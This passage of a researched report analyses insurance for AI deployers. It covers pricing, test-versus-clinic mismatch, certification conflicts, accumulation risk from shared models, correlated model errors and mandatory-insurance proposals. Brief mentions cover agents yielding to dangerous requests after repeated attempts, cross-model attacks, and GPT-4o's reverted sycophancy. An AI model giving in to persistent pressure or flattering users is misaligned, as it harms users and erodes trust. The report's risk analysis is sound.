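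The adjustments can also count the same thing twice. If the testers ran the agent with its safety filters on, the error rate already reflects the filters, and a discount for them would make the price too low. The nurse in the example justifies a separate discount only because the tests didn't include her. Similarly, the insurer shouldn't add 50 percent for health care if it took the $100,000 from medical claims that already cost more than claims elsewhere.

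Trout and colleagues want discounts large enough for clients to notice. They say nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer up to 25 percent off for excellent security. Their formula is only a sketch and has no separate term for the cost of testing. Spending $20,000 to test the clinics' agent would use up more than half the premium unless the insurer could spread the cost over other clients with the same product.

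### Why the early loss record says little about professionals

In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that use AI products (deployers) rarely appear in it.

The harms in the title suggest part of the reason. Criminals make many of the most harmful deepfakes, and authors and artists usually bring copyright suits against the company that trained the model. A clinic whose software missed a bleed fits neither case. Its patient may not know software was involved, and the patient's lawyer may leave AI out of the complaint to avoid triggering an insurance exclusion.

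Trout and colleagues add that many lawsuits end in private settlements and that agents often fail silently. A program that crashes gets noticed, but an agent can keep producing plausible wrong answers. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give a cost in dollars, so insurers can't use them to estimate an average claim. For these reasons, the fact that deployers rarely appear in the record is weak evidence that their use of AI is safe.

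Better records would still go out of date quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks agents can complete without human intervention is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start.

Longer tasks aren't necessarily riskier, but clients tend to give more capable agents more important work. An agent that only booked appointments in January might be renewing prescriptions by December. An insurer would learn very little about the new job from claims from the January work, and most of those claims wouldn't have arrived yet.

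Old incident records can overstate current risk as well as understate it. AIUC's analysis for the blueprint found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about four and a half times a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent in two years. An insurer still using the 2023 rate in 2025 would have charged about five times too much for that part of the risk. The blueprint warns that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident, and it suggests that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive.

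The clinic's scan reader probably changes less than a general-purpose agent. Its developer may update it only every few months, and its job stays the same. An insurer could reasonably use last year's record if it knew which version had read each scan.

### When the test doesn't match the clinic

Insurers that test a model avoid the problem of old claims, but they can still set the wrong price after an accurate test. A Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) presentation distinguishes two ways a model's performance can decline after training: *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes, and *concept drift*, where the cases look the same but the right answers change.

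Suppose the scan-reading software misses 2 percent of large bleeds and 20 percent of small ones. In the insurer's test set, 90 percent of the bleeds are large, so the software misses 3.8 percent overall, and the insurer agrees to pay if the miss rate exceeds 5 percent. At the clinic, only 60 percent of the bleeds are large, so the software misses 9.2 percent. The insurer will almost certainly have to pay, even though the test was accurate and the software hasn't changed.

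The insurer could have avoided this by testing the software on the clinic's old scans, though that would take more work and the clinic would have to share them. The careful clinic in the earlier comparison had already run this test itself.

Concept drift is less of a concern for brain scans than for legal advice, because a bleed will look much the same next year. A law firm's AI system that correctly advises clients on a point of law in March will give wrong advice in June if a higher court has overruled the case it relies on. For MKIII's tool, borrowers with the same income and debts may become more likely to default after interest rates rise, which helps explain why the policy excludes defaults caused by the wider economy.

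Tests of conversational agents can miss failures that develop over the course of a conversation. Trout and colleagues note that an agent that refuses a dangerous request on the first attempt may give in by the tenth. A test of 5,000 single questions would not detect this, but an anxious patient might easily ask the same thing ten times.

Some insurers can't run the tests they would like. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers can't properly evaluate the most advanced models because developers restrict access to some of them and many public tests have become too easy. The insurer AXA XL covers some losses from generative AI only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS thinks this is because an underwriter can examine a model much more easily if the client controls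 it. Most clinics and law firms don't develop or deploy their own models, so they don't qualify for this coverage.

### Shared incidents, usage logs and repeated tests

CSIS and the blueprint propose a shared database of AI incidents at NIST, modeled on the system pilots and other aviation workers use to report safety problems. CSIS calls this the cheapest of its four proposals and says the other three depend on it. Trout and colleagues want the database to record the model and version involved, the type of harm, the estimated loss, any known cause and, where possible, the system's logs.

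Insurers have resisted sharing data before. Trout and colleagues say US antitrust law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims data, so the main obstacle is that each one hopes to profit from data its rivals don't have. They argue that this advantage won't last in AI because the data will soon be outdated, so insurers would give up little by sharing.

But data that quickly become less useful to one insurer will also become less useful to everyone else. Pooled claims data would probably help insurers estimate the cost of errors more than their frequency, because the cost of a missed bleed doesn't depend much on which model missed it. Insurers could estimate that cost years before any of them had enough claims of its own. The pooled data might also reveal mistakes in how people use AI that persist from one model to the next, as the Closed Claims Project did for anesthesia.

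Developers are also unlikely to voluntarily report near misses that would embarrass them, so Trout and colleagues want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires reporting for some systems, but much of that information will go only to public authorities, so insurers can't use it.

Insurers need to know how often an AI system worked as well as how often it failed. No incident database can provide both, but usage logs could help. Trout and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the underlying models, could give insurers summary data about each client. The data might include how many requests the client sent, which model version it used, how often safety filters blocked something, and whether people stepped in when they were supposed to.

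An agent's logs could let an insurer check claims that a form can't verify. If a clinic says that a nurse checks every message about drugs, the logs could show whether the agent ever waits for her. But clients may not want such logs to exist, because they could become evidence in a lawsuit, like the written reports that lawyers discouraged after cyberattacks. A log showing that the nurse approved each message in two seconds would be very damaging. Patients might also object if details of their messages reached an insurer.

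The blueprint's third remedy is continued testing, with technical tests about every quarter and a full audit every year. Each audit has two rounds, with time between them for the client to fix problems. A client that didn't fix them could face a higher premium or lose its cover. For the scan reader, the insurer could instead require a new test whenever the developer changed the model, which would catch a bad update without waiting for the next quarterly test.

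It isn't clear how much this kind of supervision reduces losses. As evidence that it does, Trout and colleagues show that the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. But they define the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest payouts, so the gap would exist even if those insurers had only been lucky. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses grew by about 70 percent over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250 percent across the economy. This is better evidence, although the businesses that bought insurance may already have been more careful.

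### The conflict of interest, and the example of Underwriters Laboratories

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they have reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

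That is a good answer, and one an ordinary auditor couldn't give, but it applies only to agents that AIUC insures. The certificate makes a company eligible for a policy, but if the company doesn't buy one, AIUC has no claim to pay when the agent fails. Even if the company buys one, AIUC's loss depends on how much of the risk it keeps. Specialist insurance firms often arrange policies for larger insurers, which then pay most of the claims. Those insurers would have good reason to check AIUC's tests, but they might not discover a problem until claims arrived years later.

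Clients' choices create further weaknesses. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent," so a company can decide which of its products to submit. The company also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. A company can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." AIUC is a separate company from ElevenLabs, but unlike the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the US laboratory best known for crash tests, it also sells insurance to companies whose products do well in testing. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, AIUC itself recommended that "functionally independent" people review financial institutions' riskier uses of AI.

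The blueprint has a related problem, because it recommends that insurers reward clients for meeting robust standards, and AIUC sells one of the four standards it compares. The blueprint discloses this, says it applied the same criteria to all four, and lists disadvantages of AIUC-1, including that it is burdensome and changes often. It also says that only AIUC-1 requires passing scores, which a rival could easily refute if it were wrong. It is harder to know whether those scores predict losses. AIUC could help by publishing its pass rate and, eventually, the claims against certified and uncertified agents.

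Underwriters Laboratories (UL) shows how such a certifier can become widely trusted. Property insurers helped found it in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and put its mark on those that passed. Insurers came to use the mark to decide whether they could insure a product, and retailers and wholesale buyers began to look for it too. No general law made the mark mandatory, but building and electrical codes later required certification by UL or a similar body in some cases.

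UL also tested products for the whole market, so an insurer could rely on its mark without buying anything from a competitor. AIUC would move closer to that position if rival insurers used AIUC-1 in their own underwriting, especially if someone else ran the tests. UL no longer depends on insurers for funding.

The comparison between UL and AIUC is weakest on speed. In 1995 UL investigated a device that cuts the power when damaged wiring starts to spark. UL introduced a standard for the device in late 1996, and the US model electrical code required it in 1999. AIUC revises its standard quarterly, so it would go through about 16 versions in four years. Trout and colleagues note that home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though much else about homes and wiring changed in those 23 years.

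The developer of an AI agent can replace the model inside it the week after certification, whereas a toaster that passed UL's tests changes only through wear. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly test results as well as the certificate.

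## One AI model behind many policies: losses that arrive together

Doctors mostly make mistakes independently. If a tired radiologist misses a brain bleed, a radiologist at another clinic is no more likely to miss one that night. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 6,695 doctors in which those with fatigue or burnout reported more major errors, but doctors don't all get tired at once. Thousands of clinics or law firms may, however, use the same AI model, and a fault in it can affect all of them at the same time. Insurers call this *accumulation risk*, and it can lead them to refuse to cover a product they believe is safe.

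### What a small correlation does to an insurer

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss this year. The insurer should expect 100 losses, or $100 million. The *standard deviation* (SD), which measures how far a typical year strays from that average, is:

SD = L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

L is the size of each loss, n is the number of clinics and p is each clinic's chance of a loss. The *correlation* between any two clinics' losses, ρ, is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen in the same years.

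With a correlation of 0, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so most years cost between $80 million and $120 million. Raising the correlation to just 0.01 increases the standard deviation to about $100 million.

A correlation of 0.01 means that if one clinic has a loss, the chance that any given other clinic has one rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. This small correlation matters because 10,000 clinics form almost 50 million pairs, and every pair adds a little to the variation.

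Covering more clinics doesn't solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.01 between clinics' losses, the standard deviation of the total loss stays at about 100 percent of the expected loss however many clinics the insurer adds. If the losses were independent, it would be only 1 percent with a million clinics.

In the extreme case, all 10,000 clinics share one fault that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss at every clinic. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

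The correlation alone doesn't show how expensive a bad year can be. All three portfolios in this table have an average yearly loss of $100 million and a correlation of about 0.01:

| How often a bad year comes | Losses in an ordinary year | Losses in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 10 | $67 million | $400 million |
| 1 year in 50 | $86 million | $800 million |
| 1 year in 1,000 | $97 million | $3.2 billion |

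### Capital, reinsurance and price

An insurer has to hold enough money to pay claims in a bad year, and its investors expect a return on that money. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose the insurer of the 10,000 clinics follows that rule and its investors want 8 percent a year. Leaving out expenses, it would have to charge:

| Portfolio | Cost of the worst year in 200 | Capital beyond expected losses | Price per clinic |
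|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $126 million | $26 million | $10,200 |
| Correlation of 0.01, bad year 1 in 50 | $815 million | $715 million | $15,700 |
| One fault shared by all | $10 billion | $9.9 billion | $89,000 |

The average clinic is equally risky in all three cases. Trout and colleagues warn that if rare, very large losses dominate, each new policy can add more to the possible catastrophic loss than its premium adds to the money available to pay for it.

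The one-in-200 rule can also miss the worst risks. For the portfolio with a $3.2 billion loss once in 1,000 years, the one-in-200-year loss is only about $123 million, slightly less than for the independent clinics.

Insurers normally pass extreme losses on to reinsurers, which can cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes because neither causes the other. If clinics in Florida and Japan use the same AI model, one failure could leave a reinsurer owing money in both places at once. CSIS says this defeats the pooling that reinsurance relies on, and compares the risk to terrorism or a pandemic. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, considers such losses difficult to model with existing methods.

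A real fault in medical software would probably cost much less than the $10 billion example, because it wouldn't injure someone at every clinic and most injured patients never sue. But the low rate of lawsuits doesn't make claims steadier from year to year. If a bad update makes scan-reading software miss ten times as many bleeds, claims over those bleeds should eventually rise about tenfold.

### How many clients share a model

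Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, provide the foundation models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supply about 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on. A law firm may not know which model it depends on, since drafting tools from two companies can both send its documents to the same one. An insurer whose clients use ten legal products could still have most of its exposure tied to one model.

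Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a failure at one provider might not reach everyone. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps if the main model stops working, but much less if that model gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

If a thousand clinics run the same version of the scan reader, they all depend on its developer to get the next update right, even though the scan reader probably doesn't use a general-purpose model.

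Losses can also arrive together without a shared provider. A single court ruling could make thousands of clinics liable for mistakes they had expected the developer to pay for. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in the law helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. They also describe attacks that could work on many companies' models at once. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss.

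### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different models can make the same mistakes, which may limit how much an insurer can spread its risk by covering clients who use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors. In one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guessing.

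Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. In a hiring simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently. Not all of that gap is error, because there are some applicants whom every firm should reject.

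Newer research has mostly had similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. An insurer might therefore reduce its risk of simultaneous losses more by covering some clients who use open-weight models than by covering only clients who use models from two leading companies. But the open-weight models were less accurate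 on that test, so the insurer might have more claims to pay.

Comparing models in pairs can miss the cases in which all of them fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about eight (2.3 percent). Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. But Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. Similarly, the three insurance portfolios had the same correlation but very different bad years.

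The main evidence against widespread shared errors comes from medicine. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared several models' 100 worst-scoring medical cases and found little overlap between models. Medical cases are closer to a malpractice insurer's business than mathematics is, though a model's worst 100 cases may not be the ones most likely to injure a patient.

These studies show whether models fail on the same questions, but an insurer mainly worries about failures that come in the same year. Suppose every AI scan reader misses the same rare kind of bleed. Patients with that bleed will arrive at different clinics at different times, so claims will be fairly steady and the insurer can include their expected cost in its premiums. For claims to jump in one year, something has to change, such as a faulty update, a new attack or a court ruling.

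Shared errors can still hurt the insurer in two ways. If it underestimates how often one model misses that bleed, it has probably made the same mistake about the other models and charged every client too little. And a clinic that uses a second model to check the first will catch fewer mistakes than it expects. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* raises a similar concern about human reviewers, because a model trained on doctors' writing may learn the same habits of thought that mislead doctors.

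*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a report by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen. The report distinguishes *concentration*, many companies' dependence on one provider, from *correlation*, the failure of separate systems in similar ways. Insurers can find concentration by asking clients which models they use, but correlation might become visible only when similar claims or complaints appear at unrelated companies. The research relied on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it mostly reflects one large insurer's view of the problem.

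### An outage and a wrong answer

The best-known recent example of one software fault hitting many businesses is a faulty update, unrelated to AI, that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. It disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost access to essential systems. Trout and colleagues put US losses at tens of billions of dollars. Parametrix, which models technology outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. Low limits and waiting periods protected the insurers, since many cyber policies start to pay for lost business only after several hours.

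The outage was expensive, but everyone knew about it within hours. If the clinic's scan reader stops working, the radiologists can read the scans themselves, and the clinic mostly loses time and money. A scan reader that keeps working but starts missing small bleeds could do far more harm to patients before anyone notices. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL and the security firm S-RM also treat an outage at an AI provider and a harmful wrong answer as separate scenarios involving different policies.

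For lawyers, the delay could be much longer. Suppose an update makes an AI drafting tool leave the rent review clause out of one commercial lease in 200. Nobody may notice until a landlord tries to raise the rent five years later. The landlord's claim would fall on whichever insurer covers the law firm then, and thousands of other firms could have leases with the same defect in their files.

Meanwhile, insurers would keep renewing policies at the old price. If a hidden fault adds $100 million in future claims each year and takes three years to discover, insurers will eventually owe $300 million for injuries that have already happened. A single claim against each firm would look like an ordinary mistake. Someone would have to compare the files, as the anesthesiologists did, to see that the claims had a common cause.

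### How insurers limit their exposure

An insurer's simplest protection is a low limit on each policy, such as Armilla's $25 million or AIUC's $50 million. The Geneva Association says AI extensions to ordinary policies usually have separate, lower limits or special conditions. An insurer can also limit its total exposure to one model. If it will risk no more than $500 million on a model, it can cover up to 500 clinics with $1 million policies.

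Trout and colleagues recommend defining when several losses count as one event. The definition can greatly affect how much patients receive. If 1,000 patients sue a developer over the same fault and its insurer treats the claims as one event with a $50 million limit, the policy pays at most an average of $50,000 per patient.

Some insurers exclude widespread failures at the companies that provide foundation models. Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits blunt but effective, and reasonable for a new market. But excluding the provider's failures leaves the clinic uninsured against the mistakes it is least able to prevent. It also does little to reduce moral hazard, since the clinic can't repair OpenAI's model. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance is limited to roughly $300 million, or about 3 percent of a $10 billion loss.

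The exclusion may also be hard to enforce. If an AI agent tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the cause could be the provider's latest update or the clinic's own instructions to the agent. According to Hinton, Joani Green of S-RM warns that ordinary computer logs may not be enough to show what happened. American courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, so an insurer that wants to rely on this one should require clients to keep better records.

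Insurers also need to know how much they could lose on the policies they have already sold. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same models, cloud services or data sources. An insurer could ask each client on its application which ones it uses, but the answer may be out of date within months, and a product that switches between providers may not have a single answer.

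Trout and colleagues want insurers to prepare detailed disaster scenarios that define an event and estimate its cost, including losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. Nuclear insurance gives some reason to think insurers can estimate the risk of rare disasters with few past claims. Nuclear insurers once put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report from the same period put it at one in 20,000. A later study found the insurers' estimate to be roughly the right size. But nuclear insurers could send engineers to inspect the reactors, and AI insurers often can't inspect the models.

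Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* describes a presentation by analysts from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, who argued that AI alone doesn't create the single points of failure that usually concern catastrophe modelers. They still expected it to make cyber events more frequent and severe. But their argument was about cyber insurance, and thousands of defective leases wouldn't look like a cyber event.

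### The case for a government backstop

Governments sometimes agree to pay part of losses that are too large for insurers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover. According to Trout and colleagues, this froze major construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Under a 2002 US law, insurers pay the first part of a large terrorism loss, and the federal government shares the rest up to a cap.

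CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI, but to introduce it in stages. The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in layers. Each plant's private insurance pays first, currently up to about $500 million. The owners of all US reactors then contribute to a second layer of more than $15 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any losses beyond that.

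A year with $10 billion in losses from the clinics probably wouldn't justify a government backstop. It could bankrupt one insurer, but Trout and colleagues think private insurers together could withstand catastrophes in the low tens of billions. They see a much stronger case for a backstop against losses above about $50 billion, from events such as an AI-enabled biological attack. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if it made insurers, investors and customers abandon AI.

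A backstop could also make such a disaster more likely. If the government pays most losses above a certain amount, an insurer has less reason to worry about how many of its clients use the same model. Cover for the most popular model would then be too cheap, so more clinics would choose that model. The government could reduce this problem by making insurers keep a share of every large loss and charging them more if their clients all depend on one provider.

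### When a safe product is one too many

Limits on total exposure can make an insurer's refusal misleading. Suppose the insurer that will risk $500 million on one model already covers 500 clinics that use it. The 501st clinic has tested its software carefully and has a radiologist check every scan. The insurer may still refuse, and a competitor with no other clients on that model may accept the same clinic.

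An insurer might even prefer a less reliable product. Suppose it already covers the 10,000 clinics from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.01 and a bad year once in 50 years. Another clinic with the same product would cost the insurer about $15,700 a year, including the return on the extra capital. A rival product causes 50 percent more losses but runs on a model that no other client uses. A clinic with that product would cost about $15,000 a year, because its losses are no more likely to come in the bad year than in any other. If all 10,000 clinics shared a single fault, another clinic with their product would cost $89,000 a year, while one with the rival product would still cost $15,000.

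This breaks the link between price and safety that insurance needs to work as a certificate. A product may be popular because it is good, and its popularity then makes it harder to insure. The insurer is right to account for this, since the extra cost is real, but a hospital that sees only the refusal can't tell whether the software is dangerous or the insurer already covers too many of its users.

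The insurer could solve part of this problem by quoting two prices, one for the product's own risk and one for accumulation. Trout and colleagues' proposed pricing formula already calculates correlation separately. A hospital could compare products by the first price alone. The second would still give clinics a reason to choose less common models, which might make the whole system more resilient if those models fail differently.

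### Fixing a fault everywhere at once

A shared model's faults can also be easier to correct than those of human professionals. A developer can correct faulty software in 10,000 clinics with one update, while 10,000 radiologists with the same bad habit would all have to be retrained. In 2025, for example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, found that many users considered it sycophantic, and reversed the change about a week later.

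Trout and colleagues argue that frequent updates also limit hidden losses. They say companies replace much of their AI technology every few months, so a hidden software fault is less likely to cause injuries for decades, as asbestos and other toxic products did. But an update doesn't undo the harm from earlier errors, such as a clause left out of a signed lease or a patient's bleed that the old version missed.

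Updates can also spread new faults, as CrowdStrike's did. The company withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed needed manual repair, and some businesses took days to recover. It later said it would send such updates to a small group of customers first.

An insurer could require AI developers to do the same. If a developer sends each update to 100 of the 10,000 clinics first and finds the fault before sending it to the rest, the worst case costs $100 million instead of $10 billion. This should work well for crashes, which are immediately obvious. To catch missed bleeds in time, the developer would also have to retest the software after each update.

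## Proposals to require AI insurance, and whether cover makes firms careless

An insurer can demand staged updates only from a developer that wants its policy, and AI developers may not want to insure their largest risks. Suppose a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion in damage. It goes bankrupt and its victims never collect the other $90 billion, so it has little reason to pay for cover beyond what it could lose itself. Lawyers and economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, therefore proposes that the law make developers buy liability insurance. (Weil is a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI.)

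Trout wants a narrower insurance mandate with much higher coverage limits. CSIS proposes that governments license private firms, called *independent verification organizations*, to inspect AI systems, and that insurance remain voluntary.

| Proposal | Who must buy what | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weil | Developers of the most advanced models buy a minimum amount of liability cover | Their insurers |
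| Trout | A few of those developers buy cover of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes | A single specialist insurer, ideally one the developers own |
| CSIS | Nobody has to buy insurance | Licensed verifiers, whose findings insurers can use |

### How the proposals would work

In Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer, not the government, would judge the AI models, perhaps by hiring outside testers. Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a major new training run or released a model for anyone to download.

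Under Trout's proposal, a policy couldn't exclude threats that insurers usually avoid, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a developer couldn't use a *captive*, an insurance company that it owns and that insures nobody else. Without the ban on captives, Trout expects the largest companies to insure themselves and change nothing.

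Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy. Trout concludes from conversations with them that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. Cover of $300 million would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of its limit a year. There might be no sellers of cover much above $500 million.

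Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If developers don't form one, the government could force insurers to offer the cover through a joint underwriting association, as some states did for doctors in the 1970s.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes a variant in which developers would have to raise money from investors by issuing *catastrophe bonds*. These bonds pay investors a regular return, but the developer can use the investors' money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could require a developer to issue a minimum amount of these bonds before licensing it.

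The verifiers that CSIS supports would use their own technical criteria to check AI systems against goals the government sets. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. Connecticut passed the first law of this kind in 2026. From July 2027, the state can license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them.

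Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August, would give verified companies much stronger protection. If someone sued over a type of harm the verifier had checked for, the court would presume that the company wasn't liable. To overcome that presumption, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier, or hidden serious risks discovered later. If the law applied to the clinic's scan reader, a patient whose bleed it missed couldn't win just by showing that the developer had been careless.

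### What has become law

No jurisdiction appears to have passed a general law requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An August tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) covers only some states, and the enacted laws it lists deal with safety measures, transparency and, in Virginia, a study of independent verifiers.

A few narrower requirements exist. California requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Utah's insurance rule for Doctronic and similar companies applies only to those that join the state's voluntary pilot program.

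Europe came closer to a broad mandate that could have applied to hospitals and clinics. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The European Commission left that requirement out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, and later withdrew the proposal.

The main federal proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026. It would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk. Weil says Congress could add an insurance requirement with a single amendment.

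Other politicians are more interested in lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. More lawsuits would give developers a stronger reason to buy insurance, but only up to the amount they could lose.

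Some scholars doubt that governments need to act. According to CSIS, the insurance law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted," because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about claims as large as those clinics and law firms face. But a growing market wouldn't give a developer with too few assets to pay a large judgment a reason to buy $2 billion of cover.

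### Which proposals would reach a clinic or law firm

The insurance mandates that Weil and Trout have each proposed are meant for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models might help someone attack a power grid. A clinic that uses AI to read scans wouldn't have to buy insurance, and neither would the company that makes the software.

Trout also considers and rejects a mandate with limits of around $100 million that would cover many developers and the businesses that use their products. Insurers would have to spread their attention over a huge number of policyholders, so most would collect premiums and wait for claims. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, so an insurer probably wouldn't send an engineer to a clinic with a $1 million policy.

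The American Medical Association's proposal to make AI companies carry insurance would apply to the maker of an AI system that reads medical scans. Connecticut's verifiers could also assess such a system, since they will examine particular uses of AI as well as the underlying models. Verification there is voluntary, but that matters less if hospitals start asking their suppliers for the certificate.

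### What insurance does to a company's decision to take care

Whether compulsory insurance would make AI safer depends on how insurers price it. Suppose the scan reader's developer has a 10 percent chance of a $1 million loss this year. Retesting the software after every update would cost $30,000 and reduce the chance to 5 percent. The table shows the developer's expected total spending on testing, premiums and uninsured losses. It leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

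| Developer | Total without testing | Total with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay $1 million | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Fully insured at a flat premium | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Fully insured, with $40,000 off for verified testing | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Uninsured, with only $300,000 in assets | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Same small developer, with compulsory cover priced by risk | $100,000 | $80,000 |

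Suppose testing costs $30,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected losses. An uninsured developer that could pay for those losses should buy the testing, but a fully insured developer with a flat premium has no financial reason to. A discount of more than $30,000 for verified testing removes this moral hazard.

The insurer can afford a discount of up to $50,000, minus the cost of checking that the testing happened. If checking costs more than $20,000, no discount benefits both sides. If the insurer doesn't check, the developer can claim the discount and skip the testing, as applicants for cyber insurance could do with questionnaires.

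The small developer can't lose more than $300,000, so testing would save it only $15,000, and it doesn't test. Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for the full risk in advance. The premium is $100,000 without testing and $50,000 with it, so testing now saves $50,000 and is worthwhile. A victim can also collect the full $1 million.

Even with testing, the developer would now spend $80,000 a year, which might put it out of business. Weil accepts that result, arguing that if a company can't afford the premium for what it does, the system is steering it away from activities that do society more harm than good. His argument is convincing only if the premium reflects the company's own risk, not how many of the insurer's other clients use the same model.

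Compulsory insurance with a flat premium could make the small developer less careful. If testing cost only $12,000, the developer would do it without insurance, because testing saves $15,000. Once a flat-premium policy covered the loss, the developer would stop testing.

A deductible can't always fix this. The $30,000 of testing would be worthwhile for the developer only if it had to pay more than the first $600,000 of the loss, and the small developer doesn't have $600,000.

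A mandate can easily end up with something like a flat premium. Under an earlier plan by Trout (2024), for example, developers of large models would pay a fee for each training run, based on its effective computing power. The fee would discourage larger runs, but if it depended only on computing power, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of the same size.

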